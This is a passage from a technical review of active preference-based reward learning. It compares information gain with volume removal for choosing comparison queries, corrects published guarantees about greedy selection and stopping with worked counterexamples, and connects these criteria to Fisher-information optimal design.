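With few samples, the estimate is too low on average. With one sample it is always zero, because it measures how much predictions differ between sampled reward functions. With two samples, question 2 scores 0.714 if the samples fall on opposite sides and 0 if they fall on the same side, so the average estimate is 0.357, half the true value. For pairwise queries, the average shortfall with $M$ samples is at most about $0.72/M$ bits, or 0.007 bits with 100 samples.

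Random error is larger. For question 4, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.055 bits with 100 samples and 0.017 with 1,000. A program would rank question 4 above question 2 about 12 percent of the time with ten samples and about 0.1 percent of the time with 100. These figures assume independent samples. Successive steps of a Metropolis walk are correlated, so 1,000 of them give a less precise estimate than 1,000 independent draws.

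Searching for the best query biases its estimated information gain upward, because the highest of 500,000 noisy estimates probably has a positive error. The worst case is when there are no more samples than features. Some feature difference $\psi$ will then usually split the samples in half, with every $w\cdot\psi$ far from zero. If two real trajectories produce that difference, the estimate is close to 1 bit, whatever posterior the samples came from.

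### What greedy selection guarantees

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that the guarantee for volume removal also applies to information gain, measured against the optimal sequence of queries. In their proof, they stated that mutual information is submodular and never falls when the program adds a query, then cited a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher on greedy selection.

Mutual information is indeed submodular for a fixed list of queries, meaning a list that the program writes down before it hears any answer. If $a_S$ stands for the answers to a set of queries $S$, then adding query $q$ gains

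$$H(a_q\mid a_S) \;-\; H(a_q\mid w)$$

The second term does not depend on $S$, because each answer depends only on its own query and $w$. The first term cannot increase as $S$ grows, because knowing more answers cannot, on average, make another answer harder to predict.

But a program that asks one question at a time chooses each question after hearing particular answers, and those answers can make a question more valuable even when its average value does not rise. Question 4, for example, is worth 0.562 bits on its own. If the person has just picked the first option in question 2, the value of question 4 drops to 0.089 bits, because $w_4$ is already improbable. If the person picked the second option, it rises to 0.712 bits, because $w_3$ and $w_4$ are the leading candidates and question 4 separates them. The average of the two values is 0.400 bits, which is below 0.562, as submodularity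 requires. The adaptive version of the condition (Golovin and Krause, 2011) must hold after every history of answers, so it fails here.

*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives another example of an objective that has diminishing returns for fixed sets but not for adaptive choices. In it, an advertiser publicizing a product selects several advertisements one at a time and sees the effect of each before selecting the next. The 2020 journal version of the robotics paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, withdraws the guarantee because information gain is likewise submodular but not adaptive submodular.

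#### A guarantee against fixed lists

The withdrawal goes a little too far, because a weaker guarantee still holds. This guarantee compares the greedy program with the best fixed list of $k$ questions. Whatever the answers so far, the whole list can add at most as much information as the sum of what its questions would add separately. The greedy program asks the most informative question available, so its next question adds at least $1/k$ of what the list would add. On average, each question therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap between the program's total and the list's total. After $l$ questions, the program has gained on average at least a fraction $1-(1-1/k)^l$ of the information the list would give, which is at least $1-e^{-l/k}$.

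A small example shows that greedy selection can achieve only the guaranteed minimum. Suppose the reward function consists of four independent yes-or-no facts, and the person answers without error. Question X reveals facts 1 and 2, question Y reveals facts 1 and 3, and question Z reveals facts 2 and 4. Each question yields 2 bits on its own, so a greedy program may start with X. Its second question then adds only 1 bit, for a total of 3, while asking Y and Z would have yielded 4. The program gets 75 percent of the best possible total, which is the minimum the formula guarantees for $k=l=2$.

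#### No such guarantee against adaptive plans

The 2019 claim is false if "the optimal sequence" includes plans in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose one of four equally likely cases holds, and each case has 65,536 equally likely versions, so there are 18 bits to learn in total. The case question reveals which case holds, which gives 2 bits of information. Each case also has a detail question with 65,536 options. If that case holds, the answer reveals the version. Otherwise, the person always picks the first option.

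Before any answers, a detail question gives 4.8 bits on average, because it has a one in four chance of settling everything. A greedy program therefore asks one first and, if it concerns the wrong case, tries another. These two questions give 9.5 bits on average. A program that asks the case question first and then the right detail question learns all 18 bits. Greedy selection gets only 53 percent as much information with the same number of questions, but according to the claim it should get at least 63 percent.

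Nobody will compare 65,536 trajectories, but ranking just eight allows 40,320 different answers. An answer to a pairwise question can provide at most 1 bit of information, so this exact example cannot arise with pairwise questions. However, that limit does not prove a guarantee for them.

When people never make errors, greedy information gain picks the same pairwise questions as generalised binary search. Golovin and colleagues cite a result that this method needs, on average, at most $\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times as many questions as the best adaptive plan to identify the reward function, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability of any candidate. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, this factor is 7.9. Finding a plan guaranteed to be much closer to the best one is NP-hard.

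When answers can contain errors, the results depend on the kind of error. Golovin and colleagues prove that greedy information gain can perform very poorly when something besides the reward function affects several answers at once. In a version of their construction, there are 1,024 candidate reward functions, and the person may have mixed up the two buttons. Ten pairwise questions would identify the right reward function if it were known whether the buttons were mixed up, and one control question with an obvious right answer would reveal that. Eleven questions are therefore enough.

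The greedy program scores each question by how much its answer alone would reduce uncertainty about the reward function. The control question scores zero. The ten useful questions also score zero, because each answer means one thing if the buttons are right and the opposite if they are not. The only questions that score above zero check a single candidate each, and the program asks about 500 of them on average. In general, greedy selection can need on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $n$ is the number of possibilities.

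The guarantee against fixed lists does not apply here, because it requires answers to be independent once $w$ is known, and mixed-up buttons violate that. The program can restore independence by treating the state of the buttons as a second unknown and counting information about it too, which makes the control question worth a full bit. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses a similar score for when the program does not know how small a difference the person can perceive. One version counts information about the weights and this threshold together. The paper presents this version as an approximation that needs less computation, with some expected loss of performance because the goal is to learn only the weights. The button example suggests that counting both can also have an advantage.

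Golovin and colleagues also propose a criterion that does have a guarantee relative to the best adaptive plan. It pairs possibilities that call for different conclusions and counts how many pairs an answer breaks up. The guarantee is that it needs at most $2\ln(1/p'_{\min})+1$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $p'_{\min}$ is here the smallest probability of any combination of a hypothesis and a full pattern of errors. If each answer has its own independent error and there are 100 candidate pairwise questions, some pattern has a probability of at most $2^{-100}$, so the factor is at least 139 and the guarantee has little practical value.

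A faster approximation of the criterion scores a question by the expected rise in $\sum_i p(w_i)^2$, the chance that two draws from the posterior agree. The four questions in the running example score 0, 0.203, 0.203 and 0.190, which ranks them in the same order as information gain. In the experiment on economic theories, the approximation found the right theory significantly more often than information gain when the parameters of each theory were known, but information gain was marginally better when they were uncertain.

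*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy information gain is near-optimal even with persistent noise, where repeating a question does not correct an error, as long as the noise leaves the possible outcomes sufficiently distinguishable. Otherwise, greedy selection fails to pick informative tests in some problems. In the model of *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012), where the unknowns and errors are all Gaussian, the information gained depends on which measurements one takes but not on their results. Earlier answers therefore do not help choose later questions, and the best adaptive plan is a fixed list. Comparisons lack this property, as question 4 showed.

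#### Demonstrations before questions

The journal version adds another theorem that relies on greedy selection. According to this theorem, a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations before asking questions as by doing the reverse. The proof assumes that, once the demonstrations have been collected, the questions a greedy program picks are at least as informative as those it would have picked without them, which is true for a single question but not for a series.

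Questions X, Y and Z give a counterexample. Suppose a demonstration provides a slight hint about facts 3 and 4. Y and Z are then worth a little less than 2 bits each, so the greedy program starts with X and finishes with only slightly more than 3 bits. Without the demonstration, the three questions tie, and a program that starts with Y goes on to Z and learns all 4 bits. Collecting demonstrations first is still sensible because they help the program choose its questions, but it doesn't always improve the result.

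### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$, in bits, from the information gain of each query $Q$. They stop asking as soon as every available query's cost exceeds its information gain, and they give a proof that this stopping rule is optimal.

Half of the proof is sound. If some query is worth more than it costs, asking it and then stopping is better than stopping now. The other half has to show that if no single query pays, no series of queries does either. It first splits the information in a series into steps, which is correct:

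$$I(w;a_1,\dots,a_k) = I(w;a_1) + I(w;a_2\mid a_1) + \dots + I(w;a_k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

The argument then replaces each term with the value that the same query would have had at the start. This works for a fixed list because, by submodularity, the replacement can only raise the total. In an adaptive plan, the second query depends on the answer to the first. It is chosen because that answer made it valuable, so its value at the start can be much lower.

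The example with four cases shows the failure if each case has 16 versions instead of 65,536. The case question is still worth 2 bits. A detail question now has 16 options. It is worth 4 bits if its case holds, and the person picks the first option otherwise. Beforehand, the first option has probability 3/4 + 1/64 = 49/64, and the other fifteen have probability 1/64 each, so the question is worth

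$$-\tfrac{49}{64}\log_2\tfrac{49}{64} + \tfrac{15}{64}\times 6 \;=\; 0.295 + 1.406 \;=\; 1.70 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the stopping rule subtracts 2.1 bits from each question's information gain. The best single question then has a net gain of −0.1 bits, so the program stops before asking anything. But the case question followed by the right detail question gains 2 + 4 = 6 bits, which leaves a net gain of 1.8 bits after subtracting 4.2. Without the stopping rule, the greedy program would have asked exactly these two questions.

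The same thing can happen with pairwise questions. Suppose each of the four reward functions in the running example has two equally likely versions. Each reward function also has a follow-up question that separates its two versions almost without error, and people with any other reward function almost always give the same answer to it. Questions 2 and 3 still gain 0.714 bits each, and a follow-up gains about 0.54 bits if asked first. If every question costs 0.72 bits, the rule stops at once because each question gains less than it costs. Asking questions 2 and 3, then the follow-up for the reward function that their answers make most likely, gains about 2.42 bits at a total cost of 2.16 bits.

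*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* withdraws the greedy guarantee because of the same gap between fixed lists of questions and adaptively chosen ones, but keeps the stopping rule and its proof unchanged.

The rule worked well when Bıyık and colleagues tested it in simulations of four tasks, using a cost that was lower for questions whose options differ mainly in one feature. They tuned the cost on 100 simulated users so that questions stopped being worth asking at about the point where alignment had levelled off, then tested it on 100 others. The program stopped close to the point where its total information minus total cost was highest. This is evidence that the value of questions mostly declines steadily in such tasks, with no low-cost opening question that makes later ones much more valuable. It does not show whether a different plan would have been better,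 because the comparison includes only stopping points along the greedy program's own series of questions.

With exact scores, the rule can stop too early but never too late. Sampling error can make it stop too late, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the rule depends on the size of that estimate as well as on the ranking. A query with $K$ options can never yield more than $\log_2 K$ bits, so stopping is certainly right when all the available questions are pairwise and each has a cost above 1 bit. At lower costs, a program could check two questions ahead before it stops. For a pool of 500,000 pairwise queries, this means scoring 500 billion combinations of a first question, an answer and a second question, so in practice the program would have to work from a short list.

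## How information gain and volume removal differ

Written side by side, the scores for volume removal and information gain are

$$V = 1-\sum_a p(a)^2 \qquad\qquad I = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_w\,H(a\mid w)$$

Both formulas give higher scores to questions whose answers are hard to predict, but volume removal measures this with squares and information gain with logarithms. Information gain also subtracts the person's own uncertainty about which answer to give, and this matters far more than the choice between squares and logarithms.

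### When people never make errors

If people never make errors, the reward weights determine the answer, so $H(a\mid w)$ is zero and both scores depend only on the predicted probabilities $p(a)$. With two options, both scores rise as $p(a)$ gets closer to 0.5, so they rank all pairwise questions identically and pick one that halves the candidate weights if one exists.

Information gain and volume removal can rank questions differently when each question has three options. Suppose eight reward functions are equally likely. In an even question, four of them give the first option the highest reward, four give it to the second and none gives it to the third. In a lopsided question, six give the highest reward to the first option and one gives it to each of the others.

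| | Split of the eight candidates | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even question | 4, 4, 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Lopsided question | 6, 1, 1 | 0.406 | 1.061 bits |

Volume removal ranks the even question first because that question leaves 4 candidates on average, compared with 4.75 for the lopsided one. Information gain averages the logarithm of the number left, which gives more weight to the one in four chance that the lopsided question leaves only one candidate.

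Whether one ranking is better depends on the questions that follow. Suppose the program can split the remaining candidates in any way. If its later questions have two options, it needs two more questions on average after either first question. If they have three options, it needs an average of 1.5 more after the even question and 1.375 after the lopsided one. Information gain's ranking is therefore no better in the first case and saves only 0.125 questions on average in the second. The experiments that directly compare the two criteria use pairwise questions, where this kind of disagreement can't occur.

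### The missing term

When people do make errors, volume removal's score has two parts. The first, $1-\mathbb{E}_w\sum_a P(a\mid w)^2$, comes from people's indecision and is the expression that appeared by mistake in the printed proof about identical options. The second is the variance of $P(a\mid w)$, summed over the answers, which measures how much the answer probabilities differ across the candidate reward functions.

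For the four questions of the running example, the numbers are as follows.

| | Volume removal | Part due to the person's indecision | Remainder | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.405 | 0.714 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.405 | 0.714 |
| Question 4 | 0.399 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.562 |

Volume removal ranks question 1 above question 4, and information gain does the reverse. Question 1's volume removal score comes entirely from the person's indecision, whereas three quarters of question 4's comes from disagreement between the candidates. Subtracting the part due to indecision leaves scores that rank the questions in the same order as information gain does, so this subtraction could repair volume removal in this example without using logarithms.

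The two criteria rank questions 2, 3 and 4 in the same order because all three are equally hard for the person. More generally, they rank any two pairwise questions in the same order if both questions have the same average answer entropy given $w$. The criteria also converge as the assumed rationality coefficient grows, because almost every question is then easy under the model.

### Choosing among balanced questions

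A real pool contains many questions that split the posterior about evenly, and they can differ greatly in value. Suppose that after several answers only two weight vectors remain plausible, (0.95, 0.3) and (0.95, −0.3), each with probability 0.5. The program has learned that the person wants more of the first feature, but not whether they like or dislike the second. It can ask about a small difference in the second feature, $\psi$ = (0, 0.5), or a large one, $\psi$ = (0, 4).

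Volume removal gives both questions its maximum score of 0.5. With the small difference, $w\cdot\psi$ is 0.15 or −0.15, so the person picks the worse option 46 percent of the time and the answer provides 0.004 bits of information. With the large difference, the error rate is 23 percent and the answer provides 0.22 bits, more than 50 times as much.

Volume removal's choice among balanced questions is therefore close to arbitrary, because it depends on sampling error. This error slightly favours the harder questions. When all the samples make nearly the same prediction, their average tends to be closer to 0.5, so the question looks more balanced.

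Balanced questions also tend to be harder than random ones once the program has learned something. If its current estimate is roughly right, both answers can seem about equally likely only when the two options are worth about the same to the person. Volume removal should therefore produce more wrong answers than random questioning, and it does in the simulations. Information gain also has to choose from balanced questions, but it picks the ones on which the remaining candidates disagree most strongly.

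### The simulations

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues compared the criteria on four simulated tasks:

- a linear dynamical system with a six-dimensional state, whose state values are the features
- a driving simulator with four features, in which the car receives five steering and acceleration commands
- a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, with features for how far and how high the object goes, how often it flips and how close it lands to a basket
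- a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal near an obstacle, with features for its distance to the goal, the table and the obstacle, and for its speed

For each task, 100 simulated people answered questions according to the logistic model, each with a randomly drawn weight vector of length 1. The program chose its questions from 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated with random actions. The features were scaled to have a variance of 1 under random actions.

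Alignment rose faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* presents the same comparison and notes that the standard errors are mostly too small to see in the plots. Information gain still performed better when "about equal" was an allowed answer.

Bıyık and colleagues repeated the test on the first three tasks, searching over all possible actions instead of a fixed pool of 500,000 random pairs. Information gain did better again, so the fixed pool does not explain the result. They left out the Fetch arm, which takes 19 control inputs per trajectory, because the search would have taken too long.

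They also counted the simulated people's wrong answers. The table shows the average per person when people had to choose one of the two options.

| | Linear system | Driving | Tossing | Fetch arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Volume removal | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Volume removal led to between 1.5 and 2.1 times as many wrong answers as information gain. The information an answer provides falls steeply as errors become more common. If everyone answers a question wrongly 5 percent of the time, each answer can provide at most 0.71 bits. The limit is 0.19 bits at an error rate of 25 percent and 0.03 bits at 40 percent.

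Information gain reduced errors most in the early questions. This makes sense because the candidate reward functions at first rank even very different options differently, and such options are easy to compare. Later, they differ only in how they rank similar options, so no criterion can select a question that is both easy and informative.

However, Bıyık and colleagues describe information gain as only "slightly better" than random questioning at avoiding wrong answers. The large gap in the table is therefore mainly due to volume removal picking unusually hard questions, and much less to information gain picking unusually easy ones. Random questions are about as easy to answer as the ones information gain picks, but many are easy because every plausible reward function gives the same answer, so the program learns little from them. A low error count does not by itself show that a method learns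 quickly.

The alignment score in these experiments is the average cosine between the true weights and each of 100 posterior samples, rather than the cosine between the true weights and the posterior mean, so it also depends on how spread out the posterior is. If every sample is 45 degrees from the true weights but the samples surround them evenly, the score is 0.71, even though the mean points in exactly the right direction. Information gain directly targets this spread, so part of its lead could come from a more concentrated posterior rather than a more accurate mean.

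The simulated people also follow exactly the choice model the program assumes, so information gain correctly accounts for how hard each question is for them. The rewards are linear in the given features, and no task has more than six features. The simulations are good evidence that the missing term matters under these conditions, but they don't measure how large the advantage is when the model is wrong.

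### The user studies

The user studies partly address this because real people answered the questions. Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. For the robot, they dropped the speed feature and had the arm move straight to its final position.

Each participant first ranked the features, which the researchers described in plain language, and then answered 30 questions. For each question, they had to pick one of two trajectories. Fifteen questions were from volume removal and 15 from information gain, in random order, and participants did not know which questions came from which method.

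After each question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the choice had been easy. They also said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart. At the end of the driving and tossing studies, they watched one trajectory optimised for the weights learned with each method and rated which matched their preferences better, from 1 (a strong preference for the other trajectory) to 7 (a strong preference for the information gain trajectory), with 4 meaning indifference. The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this step because optimising its trajectories would have taken too much computation.

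| Outcome | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain questions easier | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer indistinguishable pairs with information gain | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | no significant difference reported |
| Preference for the information gain trajectory | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | not tested |

The result about ease is the most consistent, since it appears in all three settings. The researchers used a two-sample t-test, which is a little odd because that test assumes unrelated groups, and the same people rated both methods. If the test also counted every rating separately, it treated 15 answers from one person as 15 independent observations, which would make the p-values too small. Ignoring the pairing usually makes them too large, so it is hard to say whether the reported p-values are too small or too large.

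The table has eight tests, so a strict correction for multiple testing would require p-values below about 0.006. The three ease results and the tossing result on indistinguishable pairs meet this standard. It is unclear from the reported thresholds whether the driving result on indistinguishable pairs and the two final preferences also meet it.

The final ratings are the most important evidence, because they reflect how useful the learned weights are and do not depend on the choice model being right. Ease is weaker evidence, since a question can be easy and still teach the program nothing, as when one of the two cars crashes. The final ratings favour information gain in both settings, but they come from only 15 people. These participants first ranked the features, which was meant to make them more consistent, so they may have fitted the linear model better than people ordinarily would.

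The easy questions that information gain chooses may have a drawback. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites a 2021 study by Habibian and colleagues, which found that these questions can mislead people about what the robot has learned. The robot asks about what it is still unsure of, so a person who sees only its questions may conclude that it has learned nothing.

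### Evidence from elsewhere

The 2019 conference paper and the 2020 journal paper report the same simulations and user studies, so they count as one test of the two criteria, by one research group. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) states that information gain has outperformed volume removal on cosine similarity and on the log-likelihood of held-out answers, but this statement summarizes earlier results. The APReL library from Bıyık and colleagues includes both criteria and works with any simulator that has the standard OpenAI Gym interface, so others can repeat the comparison fairly easily.

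Volume removal can still be useful. In another study in the journal paper, 15 people taught a physical Fetch robot in two ways, first by giving five demonstrations and second by giving one demonstration and answering 15 questions chosen by volume removal. They thought the robot did the task better when taught the second way, and they preferred teaching it that way (p < 0.05 for both). The study doesn't show whether information gain would have done better still.

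The participants did not find the second method easier than giving demonstrations (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for the program to generate each question, and one found it hard to work out the point of the questions.

In simulations that also used volume removal, one demonstration followed by ten questions reached the same alignment as 30 questions alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with the Fetch arm. These runs used hand-tuned weights and only eight repetitions, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the saving of 10 to 25 questions suggests that a program that has to use volume removal could need far fewer questions with a better starting point.

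## Determinants and the volume of uncertainty

Volume removal and information gain both need a posterior over reward functions. Statisticians who plan experiments have long used a method that needs only a best guess for the weights $w$ and one matrix built from the questions. The determinant of that matrix measures how precisely the answers to a whole set of questions would determine $w$, and it shrinks when the questions overlap.

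### The determinant as a volume

Two feature differences $a$ and $b$, drawn as arrows from the origin of a plane, form two sides of a parallelogram. Its area is the absolute value of the determinant $a_1b_2-a_2b_1$. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles give an area of 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the area is 0.44, and if they point the same way, it is 0. With three features, three arrows span a slanted box whose volume is the absolute value of the determinant, and the same holds in any number of dimensions. A determinant is therefore large when the arrows are long and point in different directions.

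Determinants also measure uncertainty. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix $C$, the smallest region that holds 95 percent of the probability is an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det C}$. Two uncorrelated weights with variance 1 each give a determinant of 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the determinant is 0.19 and the area of the ellipse falls to 44 percent of what it was. Each weight is still as uncertain by itself, but knowing one would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the other.

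### The Fisher information matrix

To predict how small the ellipsoid will be, one needs to know how strongly the probability of each answer depends on $w$. Take one comparison with feature difference $\psi$, and let $p$ be the probability that the person picks A. Under the logistic model, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is $(1-p)\psi$ if the person picks A and $-p\psi$ if the person picks B. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the two answers gives

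$$p(1-p)^2\,\psi\psi^\top + (1-p)p^2\,\psi\psi^\top \;=\; p(1-p)\,\psi\psi^\top$$

Here $\psi\psi^\top$ is the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is $\psi_j\psi_k$. Because the answers are independent once $w$ is known, the contributions of several questions add up to the Fisher information matrix:

$$F \;=\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\psi_i\psi_i^\top$$

With many answers, the most likely weights are approximately Gaussian around the true weights, with covariance $F^{-1}$. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this to comparisons of text responses and point out that a comparison is very informative only if its options differ in their features and its outcome is uncertain. For example, we learn little about two chess players' skill when a champion beats a beginner, because the result was almost certain beforehand.

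In the running example, question 2 adds 0.41 to the entry of $F$ for the first weight and nothing to the other entries. Question 1 adds almost nothing because its options are nearly identical. Each comparison gives information along a single direction, so the determinant of $F$ stays at zero until there are at least as many questions as features, which is four for the driving simulator and thousands for a language model. Adding the inverse of a prior covariance matrix to $F$ makes the determinant positive from the start, since the prior supplies some information in every direction.

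### Three ways to score the matrix

A matrix can't be ranked directly, so the program has to reduce it to one number. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, review the standard choices, which statisticians name by letter:

| Criterion | What it minimises | Meaning for reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | $\det F^{-1}$ | the volume of the confidence ellipsoid for $w$ |
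| A-optimality | trace of $F^{-1}$ | the average variance of the weights |
| G-optimality | largest $\psi^\top F^{-1}\psi$ | the variance of the least certain reward difference |

D-optimality minimises $\det F^{-1}$, which is the same as maximising $\det F$. It can rank sets of questions differently from A-optimality, which minimises the sum of the variances. Suppose one set of questions leaves the two weights with variances 0.25 and 4, and another leaves them with variances 1 and 1. Then $\det F^{-1}$ is 1 for both sets, so D-optimality ranks them equally, but A-optimality ranks the second higher because its variances add up to 2 instead of 4.25.

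A-optimality's preference, however, depends on the units. If the programmer records the second feature in units that make its numbers four times as large, the second weight becomes four times smaller and its variance sixteen times smaller. The sums are then 0.5 and 1.06, and A-optimality prefers the first set. D-optimality still ranks the two sets equally, which is an advantage in reward learning, where one feature may be a speed and another an angle, and the programmer picks the scale of both.

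D-optimality does share a weakness with volume removal, in that a long thin region and a round one can have the same volume. In practice it is less serious here. Adding a question to a set multiplies the determinant of $F$ by

$$1 + p(1-p)\,\psi^\top F^{-1}\psi$$

and $\psi^\top F^{-1}\psi$ is the current variance of $w\cdot\psi$. With variances of 0.25 and 4, a question with a feature difference of length 1 and $p=0.5$ multiplies the determinant by 1.06 if it concerns the first weight and by 2 if it concerns the second. The program asks about the second, along the ellipse's longer axis. An error-free answer can halve a thin wedge in either direction, but noisy answers mostly shrink the directions that are still wide.

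Shen and colleagues choose D-optimality partly for convenience, since A-optimality requires inverting $F$ and G-optimality requires a list of the predictions that matter. All three criteria measure only how wide the uncertainty is. Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this ignores which comparisons are still undecided.

### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz equivalence

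D-optimality concerns the weights and G-optimality concerns predictions, so one would expect them to favour different questions. In 1960, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that in a linear model with constant noise they do not, provided that the design may divide the questions in any proportions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the share of questions that use feature difference $\psi_i$, and let $M=\sum_i\lambda_i\psi_i\psi_i^\top$. The following three statements are then equivalent:

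- The shares maximise $\det M$.
- The shares minimise the largest value of $\psi^\top M^{-1}\psi$ over all usable $\psi$.
- That largest value equals $d$, the number of weights.

The third statement makes the theorem useful because it lets a program verify that a design is optimal without comparing it with any other. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the theorem a design compass for this reason. Suppose the usable feature differences are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and half the questions use the first and half the second. Then $M^{-1}$ is twice the identity matrix, and $\psi^\top M^{-1}\psi$ is 2, 2 and 1.44 for the three differences. The largest value, 2, equals the number of weights, so the design is optimal even though it never uses the third feature difference.

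If the third one is instead (0.8, 0.8), its value is 2.56 and the design fails the check. The best shares are then 41 percent for each of the first two and 18 percent for the third, which makes all three values exactly 2.

A program can ask each question only a whole number of times, so a set of ten can't contain 4.1 copies of one. Huan and colleagues note that some rounding is needed after solving for the shares, and the equivalence need not hold exactly for the rounded set. There is always an optimal set of shares that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ distinct feature differences, which is 10 for the driving simulator.

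*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives a version of the theorem for logistic answers, in which each variance is weighted by $p(1-p)$. A D-optimal set of comparisons therefore minimises the largest weighted variance at one assumed value of $w$. It may leave a larger unweighted variance for a comparison with $p$ near 0 or 1, but this is often harmless because the answer is hardly in doubt.

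Some recent theory starts from predictions. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives a G-optimal design for preferences, which can be computed before training starts.

### Why a tie is not the best comparison

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, when the person likes both options equally. $F$ also contains $\psi\psi^\top$, which shrinks as the options become more alike. This suggests that the program should look for options that the person likes equally but that differ from each other.

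Suppose the program can stretch a feature difference freely without changing its direction. Write $x=w\cdot\psi$ for the resulting difference in reward. For a given $w$, the length of $\psi$ is proportional to $x$, so the information along that direction is proportional to

$$x^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

| Reward difference $x$ | Probability $p$ of the better option | $x^2p(1-p)$ |
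|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.09 |

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero to find the maximum gives $2/x + 1 - 2p = 0$, or $x(2p-1)=2$, whose positive solution is $x\approx2.4$. The most informative comparison is therefore one that the person answers in the expected way about 92 percent of the time. The questions in the running example, with $x=2.94$ and $p=0.95$, reach 94 percent of the maximum.

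The 92 percent target applies only when the goal is to estimate one number, the size of $w$ along $\psi$. With a single feature, that number only determines how consistent the person's answers are, which the alignment measure ignores.

Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities*, work out a case with more unknowns. Each product has one attribute that can take any value, such as price, and $K$ attributes with two levels each. They use the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with a very similar one based on the normal distribution. In the best design, the two products in each pair differ in every two-level attribute, and the price gap determines how likely the preferred product is to be chosen.

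| Two-level attributes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability | 0.872 | 0.826 | 0.768 | 0.690 | 0.566 |

The probability falls because a wider price gap makes the answers more predictable, which reduces the information about every weight, while the extra width helps measure only the price weight. The same argument for the logistic curve leads to maximising $x^2[p(1-p)]^{K+1}$. With one two-level attribute, the best $x$ is 1.54 and the best $p$ is 0.82. An exact tie is never the best choice here, however many attributes there are, because the differences between the products would have to cancel out and the size of the price weight would go unmeasured.

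Ties can be excellent questions when the options are very different. If $\psi$ is perpendicular to the current guess for $w$, lengthening $\psi$ leaves $p$ at 0.5, and the information grows with the square of its length. In the earlier example, the two questions have feature differences (0, 0.5) and (0, 4), and only the weights (0.95, 0.3) and (0.95, −0.3) are plausible. If the guess is the average of these two weight vectors, both questions are ties. They contribute 0.0625 and 4 to $F$, a ratio of 64, which is not far from the ratio of their information gains.

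### Where information gain, volume and determinants meet

For one type of answer, choosing the most informative set of questions and choosing the set that leaves the smallest ellipsoid are exactly the same problem. Suppose that the person, instead of picking an option, reports how much better A is than B as a number. Let question $i$ have the outcome

$$y_i = w\cdot\psi_i + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and independent across questions. Let the prior over $w$ also be Gaussian, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Before any answers, the covariance between the noise-free outcomes of questions $i$ and $j$ is

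$$K_{ij}=\psi_i^\top\Sigma\,\psi_j$$

The entropy of a Gaussian with covariance matrix $S$ is $\tfrac12\log_2\det(2\pi e S)$. The outcomes have covariance $K+\sigma^2I$ when $w$ is unknown and $\sigma^2I$ when it is known. Information gain is the first entropy minus the second, and the constants cancel:

$$I(w;y) \;=\; \tfrac12\log_2\det(K+\sigma^2I)-\tfrac12\log_2\det(\sigma^2I) \;=\; \tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{K}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

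The other form of information gain, the fall in the entropy of $w$, must give the same number. Huan and colleagues give the posterior covariance as $C=(\Sigma^{-1}+F)^{-1}$, where $F$ is now $\sum_i\psi_i\psi_i^\top/\sigma^2$. Subtracting the two entropies gives

$$I(w;y) \;=\; \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma}{\det C} \;=\; \log_2\frac{\text{ellipsoid volume before}}{\text{ellipsoid volume after}}$$

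Each bit of information halves the ellipsoid's volume. Maximising information gain means maximising $\det(\Sigma^{-1}+F)$, which is the Bayesian version of D-optimality.

The ellipsoid stays the same size when an answer gives no information about $w$, whereas the unnormalised volume in volume removal shrinks. Questions with identical options make $K$ zero, so the determinant is 1, the information gain is 0 and the ellipsoid does not shrink.

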